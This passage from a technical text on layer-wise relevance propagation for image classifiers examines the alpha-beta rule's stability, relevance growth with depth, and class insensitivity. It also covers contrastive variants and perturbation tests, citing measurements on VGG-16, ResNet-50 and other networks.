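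D only inhibits, so its relevance is negative for every β above zero, while B's relevance is positive for small β and becomes negative as β grows. Comparing heatmaps at two or three values of β can help distinguish such cases and takes little compute. A region that is already negative at β = 0.25 is safer to interpret as counter-evidence than one that becomes negative only at β = 1.

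## Numerical stability, depth and sensitivity to small image changes

A heatmap can be unstable because a division at one neuron is numerically unstable, because relevance grows as it passes through many layers, or because a tiny change to the image redistributes the relevance. The alpha-beta rule prevents the unstable divisions at every setting. How far relevance can grow depends heavily on β. The heatmap mostly changes smoothly under small changes to the image, with two exceptions, one of which disappears at β = 0.

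### Denominators that cannot cancel

The alpha-beta rule divides each contribution to a neuron by the sum of all contributions with the same sign, rather than by the neuron's total, so no share can exceed 1. That sum can be small only if every contribution in it is small, so the numerators shrink with the denominator.

Summing positive and negative contributions separately also protects the alpha-beta rule from rounding errors. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. For contributions of 8 and −7.999999, the total should be 0.000001, but it comes out about 5% too small because nearly all the digits cancel. The basic rule divides by this total, so its messages are about 5% too large. Adding only numbers of the same sign avoids this cancellation.

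Nyiri and Gibaru blame small denominators for the basic rule's poor heatmaps. They trained a network with three fully connected layers on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds. It classified 91% of the validation images correctly, yet the pixels that the basic rule ranked highest were not very informative. They also found the rule's results on VGG-16 disappointing.

Small denominators seem to be only part of the problem, at least for VGG-16. In a ReLU network, the basic rule equals gradient times input, which can be computed without division, so the same heatmap would appear without any small denominators. The underlying problem is that large contributions nearly cancel at many neurons. The alpha-beta rule helps partly because its arithmetic is safer, but also because it distributes relevance in different proportions.

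The gamma rule lacks this protection because it adds positive and negative contributions in one denominator. This is harmless at an active ReLU neuron without a positive bias, where the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones. But in networks whose hidden values take both signs, a neuron with nonzero relevance might have contributions of 0.01 and −10. With γ = 1000, the denominator is 1001 · 0.01 − 10 = 0.01, and the messages are 1001 and −1000 times the neuron's relevance. Alpha-1-beta-0, which the gamma rule approaches for large γ, would send 1 and 0 times the relevance.

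### How much relevance can grow with depth

Bounded messages at each neuron can still build up over many layers. Let T be the total absolute relevance in one layer. Since a neuron's messages have a combined size of at most α + β times its own relevance, all the messages from that layer together come to at most (α + β) · T. Messages that meet at a neuron in the layer below can cancel, but they cannot add up to more than their combined size. This gives

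T_below ≤ (α + β) · T_above = (1 + 2β) · T_above

The absolute relevance equals the absolute score at the start of the backward pass, and after n layers it is at most (1 + 2β)ⁿ times that score. Gibaru and Nyiri state the same bound for networks with skip connections, where n is the length of the longest path.

For alpha-1-beta-0 the factor is 1, so absolute relevance cannot grow, while for alpha-2-beta-1 it can grow by a factor of up to 3ⁿ over n layers. In the earlier example, two layers turned a relevance of 1 into positive and negative totals of 5 and −4, and a third layer can turn these into 14 and −13. The net total is still 1, so comparing the sum of the heatmap with the score would not reveal the growth.

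In their analysis of averaged heatmaps, Binder and colleagues derive a different limit. They bound the range of values that any one pixel's relevance can take, as a fraction of the score. The width of this range is 1 for β = 0, and for β above zero it is at most

2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

The argument above also limits this range. No pixel's relevance can be further from zero than the total relevance of the same sign, and the sizes of the positive and negative totals add up to at most (1 + 2β)ⁿ.

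| Layers | (1 + 2β)ⁿ, β = 0.25 | Binder and colleagues, β = 0.25 | (1 + 2β)ⁿ, β = 1 | Binder and colleagues, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 59 | 243 | 768 |
| 10 | 58 | 5,700 | 59,000 | 790,000 |
| 16 | 660 | 1.4 million | 43 million | 3.2 billion |

The simpler bound is never larger than Binder and colleagues' bound, and the difference comes from one step in their proof. The positive relevance in a layer is at most (1 + β) times the positive relevance in the layer above plus β times the negative relevance there. Binder and colleagues replace the second term with a limit as large as the first, which adds a factor of 2 at every layer. Their formula therefore tends to 2ⁿ⁻¹ as β approaches zero, while the simpler bound tends to 1, the correct width at β = 0. A very small β thus carries less risk than their formula implies.

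Both bounds are worst cases that require positive and negative messages to almost never arrive at the same neuron. In a convolutional network they constantly do, and they partly cancel. On VGG-16 under alpha-2-beta-1, the pixels received 68% of the score on average, and 20% of their absolute relevance was negative. These averages imply an absolute total of about 1.1 times the score, compared with a worst case of 3¹⁶, or 43 million, times.

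The results are worse for ConvNeXt-Tiny, where Gibaru and Nyiri found that repaired alpha-2-beta-1 raised the absolute relevance to a median of 21 times the score. Since relevance still summed to the score, positive relevance was about 11 times the score and negative relevance about −10 times. The longest path through the network has about 100 steps, so the worst case is growth by a factor of around 10⁴⁸. The measured growth averages only about 3% per step, but even this means relevance can't be read as a share of the score. One patch could hold 300% of the score and another −250%.

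This network probably amplifies relevance so much more partly because of its residual sums, though the experiment did not isolate their effect. If the skip connection contributes 10 to a sum and the block contributes −0.1, the basic rule passes about 1.01 to the skip connection and −0.01 to the block per unit of relevance, while alpha-2-beta-1 passes 2 and −1. Under alpha-2-beta-1, a block that changed its input by 1% therefore receives as much relevance, in absolute size, as the whole sum had.

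Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which balances excitation and inhibition over the whole network, can count inhibition without exponential growth. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that its total absolute flow is at most e (about 2.7) times that of its reference. In a ReLU network with λ = 1, the reference carries at most twice the score through each layer, so the limit on total flow grows only in proportion to depth. The method is much slower, however, taking 93 seconds per image on VGG-16 compared with 0.26 seconds for repaired alpha-2-beta-1.

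### Averaging heatmaps over altered copies

The range of possible values matters when averaging heatmaps over several altered copies of an image, because an average over few copies depends on which copies were drawn. For example, a pathologist's software might vary the colours of a tissue slide to check which regions stay relevant. SmoothGrad, a method for cleaning up noisy gradients, averages over copies with added random noise.

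Binder and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities. For the average of m heatmaps to lie within a distance t of its long-run value at a given pixel, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

m ≥ (range)² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

With a range of 1, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 185 copies. A tolerance of 0.1 is too coarse for a single pixel, because a 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels and most hold a tiny share of the score. Under alpha-1-beta-0, however, the total relevance of any fixed region also lies between 0 and 1, so the same 185 copies are enough to estimate the share of, say, the left half of the image to within ten percentage points.

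For alpha-2-beta-1, the guarantee quickly stops being useful as the number of layers grows. The required number of copies grows with the square of the range, so even the tighter bound gives about 15,000 copies for two layers and more than 10¹⁷ for sixteen. Fewer copies may be enough in practice, but the number needed has to be measured.

Binder and colleagues emphasise that their bounds do not depend on the size of the network's weights. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator of each share equally, so the share stays the same. The corresponding bound for the gradient contains the product of all layers' weight norms, so doubling the weights in ten layers makes that bound 1,024 times as large.

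Part of this advantage arises because the bounds for the alpha-beta rule apply to relevance as a fraction of the score, whereas the gradient is not divided by the score. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights in ten layers also multiplies the score by 1,024, so gradient times input as a fraction of the score would not change either.

The experiments support this reading. Binder and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny). For each photograph, they made two sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies, with either random noise or changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They then averaged the heatmaps in each set and measured the distance between the two averages. With 50 copies per set, the distance for gradient times input was 52 to 38,000 times as large as for the two alpha-beta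 settings. Most of this difference disappeared when they first scaled each average to the same overall size. The table shows the distance for gradient times input divided by the distance for each setting, after scaling.

| Network | Alteration | Compared with alpha-1-beta-0 | Compared with alpha-2-beta-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | noise | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | colour and contrast | 2.4 | 0.9 |
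| ResNet-50 | noise | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-50 | colour and contrast | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | noise | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | colour and contrast | 3.1 | 1.3 |

Alpha-1-beta-0 was clearly more consistent than gradient times input in every case. Alpha-2-beta-1 had a clear advantage only for noise, and on EfficientNet-V2-S it was slightly worse for changes in colour and contrast. The ratio of the two columns shows that the averages for alpha-2-beta-1 differed by 2.3 to 2.7 times as much as those for alpha-1-beta-0. Since the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of copies, alpha-2-beta-1 would need roughly five to seven times as many copies for the same consistency. This increase is considerable, but far smaller than the one in the worst-case bounds.

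The gamma rule with γ = 1000 gave nearly the same figures as alpha-1-beta-0 on the two convolutional networks. On Swin-V2-Tiny it was less consistent than gradient times input, with ratios of 0.7 for noise and 0.3 for colour changes. That network's hidden values can be positive or negative, so near-zero denominators like those described above are a likely cause. Binder and colleagues also derive a bound for the gamma rule, but only for neurons whose inhibition is less than √γ times their excitation, and they did not check whether the networks met this condition.

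### When a neuron switches on

Most of these alterations are easy to see, but it also matters whether the heatmap changes smoothly when the image changes imperceptibly. Gibaru and Nyiri show that it does under the basic rule as long as no ReLU switches on or off and no max-pooling neuron selects a different input, since each pixel's relevance is then its value times a constant. Under the same conditions, the alpha-beta rule's heatmap also changes continuously, provided that no contribution changes sign.

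Problems arise at the switches. In this example, the earlier neuron with contributions of 3, 2 and a third close to −5, whose messages jump under the basic rule, is a hidden neuron j. It passes its activation to the output with a weight of 1, and the output also receives 9 and −2 from other neurons. The table shows the messages from j to its three inputs as the third contribution becomes more negative.

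| Third contribution | Activation of j | Basic rule | Alpha-1-beta-0 | Alpha-2-beta-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 3, 2, −4 | 0.48, 0.32, 0 | 1.92, 1.28, −1.60 |
| −4.9 | 0.1 | 3, 2, −4.9 | 0.05, 0.03, 0 | 0.19, 0.12, −0.16 |
| −4.99 | 0.01 | 3, 2, −4.99 | 0.005, 0.003, 0 | 0.019, 0.012, −0.016 |
| −5.01 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Under every rule in the table, the relevance that j receives from the output shrinks as j's activation falls. The basic rule divides this relevance by the equally small activation, so the messages keep their size until j switches off, then drop abruptly to zero. The alpha-beta rule multiplies the relevance by shares that cannot exceed 1, so the messages shrink gradually to zero as j approaches the point where it switches off.

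The basic rule's messages just before they vanish are 3, 2 and −5, which add up to zero. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the jumps always cancel in this way, so they don't show up in the total relevance.

The relevance assigned by the repaired alpha-beta rule also jumps when a neuron gains its first inhibitory input, which can happen when a ReLU neuron in the layer below switches on. With α = 2 and β = 1, that ReLU neuron, as the only inhibitory input, receives a message equal in size to the relevance of the neuron above but opposite in sign, however small its own activation is.

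A small network in Gibaru and Nyiri's paper shows how much such a jump can change the input relevances. The network has two inputs and a bias, and its score is 10. When a hidden neuron switches on and gives the output its first inhibitory contribution, the score hardly changes, but the relevances of the two inputs and the bias under repaired alpha-2-beta-1 change from 6, 2 and 2 to 22, −16 and 4. The second input goes from mild support for the class to the strongest evidence against it. Under alpha-1-beta-0, the relevances stay at 6, 2 and 2 because the rule gives inhibitory contributions zero weight.

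In VGG-16 this exception should be rare, since most neurons have hundreds or thousands of inputs and probably already receive some inhibition. It is more likely in residual sums, which have only two contributions. In a network like ConvNeXt-Tiny, a hidden value crossing zero is enough to cause the jump, even without a ReLU.

### Ties in max-pooling and the noise test

No choice of α and β prevents relevance from jumping between inputs at max-pooling neurons. Suppose a score is the larger of two inputs, both close to 1. If the first is slightly larger, it receives all the relevance. A tiny change that makes the second larger moves all the relevance to the second. This happens under every rule that, like the usual treatment, assigns a max-pooling neuron's relevance to its largest input.

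When a different neuron wins a pooling window, the effect on the explanation is often modest. The neurons in a window are neighbours that detect the same pattern in largely overlapping patches of the image, so the switch mostly shifts relevance a short distance. If the old and new winners pass relevance down to the pixels in identical proportions, the pixel relevance stays the same.

The noise test by Gibaru and Nyiri shows how these effects combine on VGG-16. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs, which changed the logit by a median of 0.000005. The noise switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU neurons on or off and changed which neuron had the largest value in 2,785 pooling windows. The median change in the heatmap, measured as the sum of the absolute changes at all pixels, was as follows:

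| Rule | Change in the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | 1.5% |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 0.06% |
| Alpha-2-beta-1, repaired | 0.073% |
| Activity-dependent rule, β from −1 to 0 | 0.11% |

The basic rule's heatmap changed 25 times as much as the alpha-1-beta-0 heatmap and about 20 times as much as the alpha-2-beta-1 heatmap. The small difference between the two alpha-beta rules suggests that inhibitory relevance alone does little harm to continuity on this network. The activity-dependent rule never produces negative relevance for a positive score, yet its heatmap changed more than the alpha-2-beta-1 heatmap.

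The result agrees with the theory but does not show which kind of jump caused it. Changes of winner outnumbered ReLU switches by about 16 to 1, and they can also disturb the basic rule, perhaps more than the other rules, because its relevances at individual neurons are larger and more erratic. The noise was hundreds of times smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. The test therefore measures sensitivity to differences too small for such a photograph to record, and gives little evidence about the effects of compression, lighting or a slight change of viewpoint.

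### Whether a stable heatmap is a better one

If neither the image nor the score has changed noticeably, it seems reasonable to expect the explanation to stay the same. But one could argue that it should change when a different set of neurons becomes active, because an accurate explanation should reflect that difference.

The switching neuron in the table above can be used to check that reply. When its contributions are 3, 2 and −4.9, removing the third input would raise its activation from 0.1 to 5, an increase of 4.9. When they are 3, 2 and −5.1, the neuron is off, and removing the third input would raise its activation from 0 to 5. The third input's effect is almost the same in both cases, yet its relevance under the basic rule jumps from −4.9 to 0. More generally, a network of ReLU and max-pooling layers computes a continuous function, so the effect of replacing an input with a fixed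 value changes continuously as the image changes. An explanation meant to describe such effects therefore does not need to jump.

But the same example also shows a weakness of the stable rules. Just before the switch, alpha-2-beta-1 gives the third input a relevance of −0.16 and alpha-1-beta-0 gives it zero, although removing the input would raise the score by 4.9. Of the three rules, only the basic rule gives it a relevance close in size to this effect while the neuron is on. The alpha-beta heatmaps change smoothly here because alpha-2-beta-1 has already reduced the relevance of a strong inhibitory input to almost nothing, and alpha-1-beta-0 never shows that input.

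A rule that spread the score evenly over all pixels would be more stable than any of these, but it would produce the same heatmap for every classifier with that score. Stability alone is therefore not enough to rank rules. It is more useful for comparing heatmaps that depend about equally on the classifier, and for deciding how much detail to trust. A region that keeps its relevance across slightly altered copies of a photograph deserves more attention than one that appears in only some of them.

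The same doubt applies to the independence from weight norms. Binder and colleagues describe it as robustness against large weights, and also use it to explain why LRP heatmaps change little when a network's weights are replaced with random ones. The second claim does not strictly follow, because a range of 0 to 1 allows any non-negative heatmap, and the shares within that range still depend on the weights. But if the heatmaps do change little under random weights, some of their stability may come from being insensitive to what the network has learned.

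## Whether the explanation depends on the class being explained

To check directly whether a heatmap is too stable, one can keep the network and the photograph fixed and change only the class. In a photograph of a zebra next to an elephant, the heatmap for "zebra" should mark the zebra, and the heatmap for "elephant" should mark the elephant. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tried this on VGG-16 with the zB rule at the pixels and the positive-only rule everywhere else. The two heatmaps were practically the same, and each marked both animals.

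In tests of other ImageNet photographs on VGG-16, GoogLeNet and the older AlexNet, each photograph's heatmaps for its three most probable classes were almost identical. A fourth heatmap, for ten classes drawn at random from the hundred most probable, also looked the same.

### The argument from matrix products

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, argue that the positive-only rule must tend toward this result in a deep network. Their argument starts from the fact that, for a given image, the shares that the rule assigns in one layer are fixed numbers. Write input i's share of neuron j's relevance in row i and column j of a matrix Z. One step of the backward pass is then a multiplication:

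R_lower = Z · R_upper

Under alpha-1-beta-0, no entry of Z is negative, and each column sums to 1 if biases receive no relevance. The whole backward pass is a product of such matrices:

R_pixels = Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n · v

Here v holds the logit of the explained class and zeros for all other classes. The matrices depend on the image but not on the class, so the explanation for a class is one column of the matrix product multiplied by that class's logit.

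Under certain conditions, a product of non-negative matrices provably approaches a rank-one matrix as more matrices are multiplied. All columns of a rank-one matrix are multiples of a single column c, so every class then gets the heatmap c times some number. The last layer, which decides between the classes, affects only that number, and its effect disappears when software adjusts the colour scale.

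This happens because the rule averages repeatedly. The entries in each column of Z_2 are non-negative and sum to 1, so each column of Z_1 · Z_2 is a weighted average of the columns of Z_1. Another layer averages those columns again. Averages can't be further apart than the most distant columns they combine, so each layer brings the columns closer together or leaves their spread unchanged.

Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Class 1 starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and class 2 with all of it on the second.

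| Layers passed | Class 1 | Class 2 | Difference at the first neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.571, 0.429 | 0.571, 0.429 | 0.000006 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 0.3 of its previous size. The relevances for both classes approach the shares 4/7 and 3/7, which depend only on the matrix. Although the two classes started from entirely different evidence, after ten layers their relevances are too similar to tell which class they explain.

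### The theorem's conditions and the effect of convolutions

The theorem requires a sequence of non-negative matrices that are bounded in size and converge to a limit. No column of the limit matrix may be zero, and no two may be orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no nonzero entry in the same row, which here means that two neurons share no excitatory input. If the columns were (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron would pass all its relevance to a different neuron in the layer below, and the relevance for the two classes would never mix.

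The theorem is about infinite products, so its relevance to a 16-layer network depends on how fast the product converges. Sixt and colleagues simulated a chain of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. When the entries were non-negative, the columns converged exponentially fast, even with half of the entries set to zero. After seven multiplications, the columns agreed to within floating-point precision. However, the simulation treated all filters as covering a single position, omitting the main factor that slows convergence in an image network.

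In a fully connected layer, each neuron takes input from the whole layer below, so the columns overlap and the conditions hold. In a convolutional layer, two neurons at opposite ends of the image share no inputs, so their columns are orthogonal. With 1×1 filters, relevance stays at its position, and the convergence affects only how relevance at that position is divided among the channels. With 3×3 filters, neighbouring positions share inputs, so relevance spreads sideways, but slowly. Convergence across the whole image therefore takes more layers than in a fully connected network.

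The slowing has a limited effect. The last stage of ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 positions, which a few successive 3 by 3 filters can span, and Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence across the image there. In VGG-16, relevance passes through three fully connected layers before it reaches any convolutional layer, which probably removes much of the difference between classes. This is one reason some composites use the basic rule in the fully connected layers.

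### What changes when beta is above zero

When β is above zero, the matrices contain negative entries, so the theorem no longer applies. Suppose one neuron is excited by input 1 and inhibited by input 2, and a second neuron is excited by input 2 and inhibited by input 1. Under alpha-2-beta-1, the matrix columns are (2, −1) and (−1, 2).

| Layers passed | Class 1 | Class 2 | Difference at the first neuron |
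|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5, −4 | −4, 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 14, −13 | −13, 14 | 27 |

The difference triples with each layer instead of shrinking. Each column of the product is still a weighted sum of earlier columns, but one weight is negative, so the sum can lie outside the range of those columns.

A heatmap can be uninformative even when the difference between the classes grows. After three layers, the two classes have almost exactly opposite relevances. When rescaled to keep its entries from growing, the product also approaches rank one, so the class determines only the sign of the pattern.

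The difference can also shrink under alpha-2-beta-1. Suppose two neurons share a single inhibitory input and divide their excitation slightly differently, with columns (1.2, 0.8, −1) and (0.8, 1.2, −1). Classes that differed by 1 at the upper neurons then differ by 0.4 at each of the first two inputs and by nothing at the third. Neurons in the same layer of a trained network may resemble either example, so the effect of this setting has to be measured.

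### Measurements on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues ran three tests on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, using 200 validation images per network. The small network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes.

One test used structural similarity (SSIM) to compare the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class. SSIM compares two images window by window and equals 1 if they are identical. The methods that converged in the cosine test below had values very close to 1, and the others had values between 0.4 and 0.8. For a single photograph on VGG-16, the alpha-1-beta-0 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable, even in a map of their differences.

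Another test replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), arguing that an explanation useful for debugging a model must depend on what the model has learned. The methods split into the same two groups, and one group's heatmaps stayed nearly the same even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the alpha-1-beta-0 heatmap, which is expected if that layer controls only a scale factor. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared the inverted heatmap and kept the higher similarity.

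The third test checks the matrix product directly. It replaces the relevance at some layer with two different sets of random numbers, one at a time, and passes each set down through the network. If the product has rank one, the two results point in the same direction apart from sign. The test measures this with the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction. It used five random vectors per image, for 1,000 runs.

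| Setting | Result of the cosine test |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | no convergence |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | among the fastest to converge; median above 0.999999 even on the small network |
| Alpha-2-beta-1 | at least 0.99 |
| Alpha-5-beta-4 | less convergence on VGG-16, but still considerable on ResNet-50; noisier heatmaps |

Alpha-2-beta-1 converges in practice, although the theorem does not predict it. Sixt and colleagues included α = 5 because their simulated matrices kept converging until the weight on the negative entries reached about 4. A large enough β can preserve the influence of the upper layers, but it also adds noise, as one would expect, since positive and negative relevance grow with depth.

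Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine test separately at each position in convolutional layers, so a value near 1 shows only that the division of relevance among channels at that position no longer depends on the layers above. The amount of relevance that reaches the position could still differ between classes. Comparing heatmaps for different classes avoids this limitation, and the results support the same conclusion.

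More recently, Gibaru and Nyiri ranked the pixels in 50 Imagenette photographs by absolute relevance, once for the class that VGG-16 predicted and once for the class it ranked second. The rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they agree, was 0.76 for the basic rule and 1.00 for both alpha-1-beta-0 and repaired alpha-2-beta-1.

The two heatmaps should differ, even though the two most probable classes are often similar, like two breeds of dog, and the network may well use the same evidence for both. The basic rule gave clearly different rankings for the same pairs. Since its relevances equal gradient times input on this network, those differences reflect real differences in how the two logits respond to the pixels. For alpha-2-beta-1, a high correlation does not necessarily mean that the heatmaps look alike. The correlation uses absolute values, so it would be 1 even if the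 second heatmap were the first with its colours reversed.

A correlation over all 50,000 or so pixels also gives most of its weight to pixels that no viewer would notice. *CASE* (2025) proposes instead measuring how much the top-ranked features for two classes overlap. A small shift among the brightest pixels would change this overlap even if it left the overall ranking almost unchanged.

The averaging described by Sixt and colleagues fits the measurements better than the explanation from Gu and colleagues, who attribute the effect to the pattern of active ReLU neurons and the winners in max-pooling. These determine which neurons can receive relevance, and they are the same for every class. But the basic rule uses the same active neurons and winners, and its heatmaps do depend on the class. The averaging, by contrast, occurs under the positive-only rule but not under the basic rule.

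Such a strong effect may have gone unnoticed for several years because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, most ImageNet photographs show one kind of object, so a heatmap of whatever stands out looks right for the correct class. They add that the problem may matter little in some applications. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, the damage shows in local features, and a scan contains little evidence for a competing class.

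### The critique of randomisation tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to judging methods by how much their heatmaps change under random weights. The heatmaps of several LRP variants change little when the top layers are randomised, yet these variants clearly outperform gradient times input on a test that blurs the most relevant regions and measures the drop in the score.

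Part of the conflict comes from noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance, and c is a small constant. For two unrelated heatmaps the covariance is zero, and the factor is close to zero if the variances are large. A method that returned random numbers would produce unrelated heatmaps before and after the randomisation, and would get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient times input, and with it the basic rule, gains an advantage that has nothing to do with explaining the network.

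Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no layer above them can, trained or random. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder, Weber and colleagues proved this for two equally large groups of neurons that feed into the same neuron through random weights centred on zero. If activations in one group are at least five times as large as in the other, and the strong group's summed contribution is positive, the weak group's sum exceeds it with a probability of at most about 6%. An accurate heatmap should therefore keep highlighting many of the same regions.

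Skip connections add to this. When Binder, Weber and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were strongly correlated, because most of the signal bypassed the layer. The heatmap also barely changed, as one would expect.

They accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations, and would keep the test as a yes-or-no check on whether this happens at all, but they reject ranking methods by the amount of change. In the 2023 conference version, they put the point more mildly and warn that the test "can be overinterpreted" if it becomes the main criterion. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes, one that uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise and one that needs no similarity measure.

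This critique seems right about the ranking of methods, and it weakens one of the three tests that Sixt and colleagues ran, but it has much less force against the other two. Changing the class leaves the trained network intact, so the objection to implausible half-random models doesn't apply. A rank correlation of 1.00 is also much stronger than mere overlap between heatmaps, which one could still argue is expected because all classes draw on the same strong activations. The cosine test doesn't change the network's weights either, and the noise argument concerns methods that do well on similarity measures, whereas the problem here is a method whose outputs are nearly identical.

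Blurring tests usually use heatmaps for the predicted class, which is normally the class of the main object. A heatmap that marked the main object regardless of the class being explained would do well on these tests, so good results do not refute the objection that the explanation doesn't depend on the class.

### Subtracting the heatmaps of other classes

If the heatmaps for all classes share a large common part, subtracting one from another should remove it. Zhang and colleagues had already done this for excitation backpropagation, and Gu and colleagues adapted the idea to LRP. Their contrastive LRP computes the heatmap R for the class in question and a second heatmap R_dual for its opposite, and keeps the positive part of the difference:

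R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

They tried two versions of the opposite of the explained class. The first spreads the explained class's score evenly over all other classes and propagates it from there. The second flips the sign of the weights into the explained class, so that R_dual traces the inputs that lowered that class's logit. In terms of the alpha-beta rule, the second version sets both α and β to 1 at the output neuron and uses alpha-1-beta-0 below it.

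On the photographs with a zebra and an elephant, both versions marked only the animal whose class was being explained. Gu and colleagues also took the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, replaced a patch of 9 by 9 pixels around the most relevant pixel with average values, and measured how far the activation of the correct class fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
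| LRP, positive-only | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive, all other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Subtraction helped noticeably on AlexNet and only slightly on VGG-16. The last row gives reason to doubt the test. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, had the best result on VGG-16, even though Sixt and colleagues showed that its heatmaps stay the same when that network's last layer is randomised. The test therefore measures how well a method finds the main object at least as much as how well it tells classes apart.

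Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, improved both the method and the test. With 1,000 classes, spreading the subtraction evenly gives the elephant only 1/999 of it, no more than a class that has nothing to do with the photograph. Their version weights each class by its probability. If ŷ_t is the probability of the explained class t and ŷ_n that of another class n, the backward pass starts with

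ŷ_t · (1 − ŷ_t) for class t, and −ŷ_t · ŷ_n for class n

If the probabilities are 0.6 for the zebra, 0.3 for the elephant and 0.1 for all other classes combined, the starting values are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06, so the elephant accounts for three quarters of the subtraction.

Their test explains the class that VGG-16 considers second most probable, which often belongs to a less prominent object. At all five patch sizes, from 1 to 9 pixels, masking the most relevant patch lowered the probability of this class more for their method than for any other. With ordinary LRP, masking the patch raised the probability, presumably because the most relevant pixel lay on the main object and the patch hid evidence for the top class. This is the most concrete evidence that class insensitivity can make a heatmap misleading, because anyone using the LRP heatmap to find evidence for the second class would have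 looked in the wrong place.

Sixt and colleagues argue that subtraction does not prevent the convergence, because the remaining difference passes through the same matrices. To see how subtraction can fail, suppose every layer has three neurons and a matrix with columns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Relevance for classes A, B and C starts on the first, second and third neuron, respectively.

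| Layers passed | A minus B | A minus C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, −1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 1 | 0.3, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.063, −0.001, −0.062 | 0.125, 0, −0.125 |

After three layers, the two contrasts have nearly the same pattern. The evidence for B was on the second neuron, but the negative relevance is now on the third. Subtraction has removed the pattern that all classes share, and the remainder has converged to the next most persistent pattern.

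In a convolutional network, that persistent pattern is likely to be the coarse location of the objects, because relevance moves sideways so slowly. This would explain why contrastive LRP can separate a zebra from an elephant standing beside it. The method should do worse with classes that differ only in fine detail at the same place, and Gu and colleagues report that the heatmaps for similar classes remain similar. Iwana and colleagues note that evenly spread subtraction has particular trouble with birds, of which ImageNet has about 60 classes. Their own version does poorly when the object fills the whole image or is only a small part of it.

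A contrastive heatmap shows which pixels favour the zebra over the alternatives. It no longer divides up the logit, because the starting values add up to zero and, if the biases take no share, so do the pixel relevances before the negative part is removed. A region that supports both animals equally disappears from the heatmap, even if the zebra's logit depends heavily on that region.

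## Tests of how well each setting reflects the classifier

A heatmap can look convincing even when it marks pixels the classifier hardly uses. Perturbation tests check for this by altering the pixels the heatmap ranks highest and measuring how far the class score falls. Localisation tests compare the heatmap with the outline of the object in the image.

### From flipping pixels to blurring patches

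The original LRP experiments used handwritten digits and the basic rule. Pixel values ran from −1 for white to 1 for black, so multiplying a pixel by −1 swapped black and white. Flipping the most relevant pixels first made the prediction for the correct digit fall quickly, until the network chose another digit. Flipping the pixels with relevance closest to zero first lowered the prediction much more slowly.

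In a photograph, it is less clear what should replace a pixel. A grey box may hide a flower, but it won't hide a grey road. In their 2015 paper on evaluating heatmaps, Samek and colleagues therefore replaced small regions with random values:

1. Compute the heatmap for the predicted class and rank non-overlapping regions of 9 by 9 pixels by their relevance.
2. Replace the pixels of the top region with random values and record the new score.
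3. Do the same with the next region, leaving the earlier changes in place, until 100 regions (about 16% of the image) have gone.

If f(x⁽⁰⁾) is the original score and f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) the score after k regions, the result for one image after L steps is the average drop:

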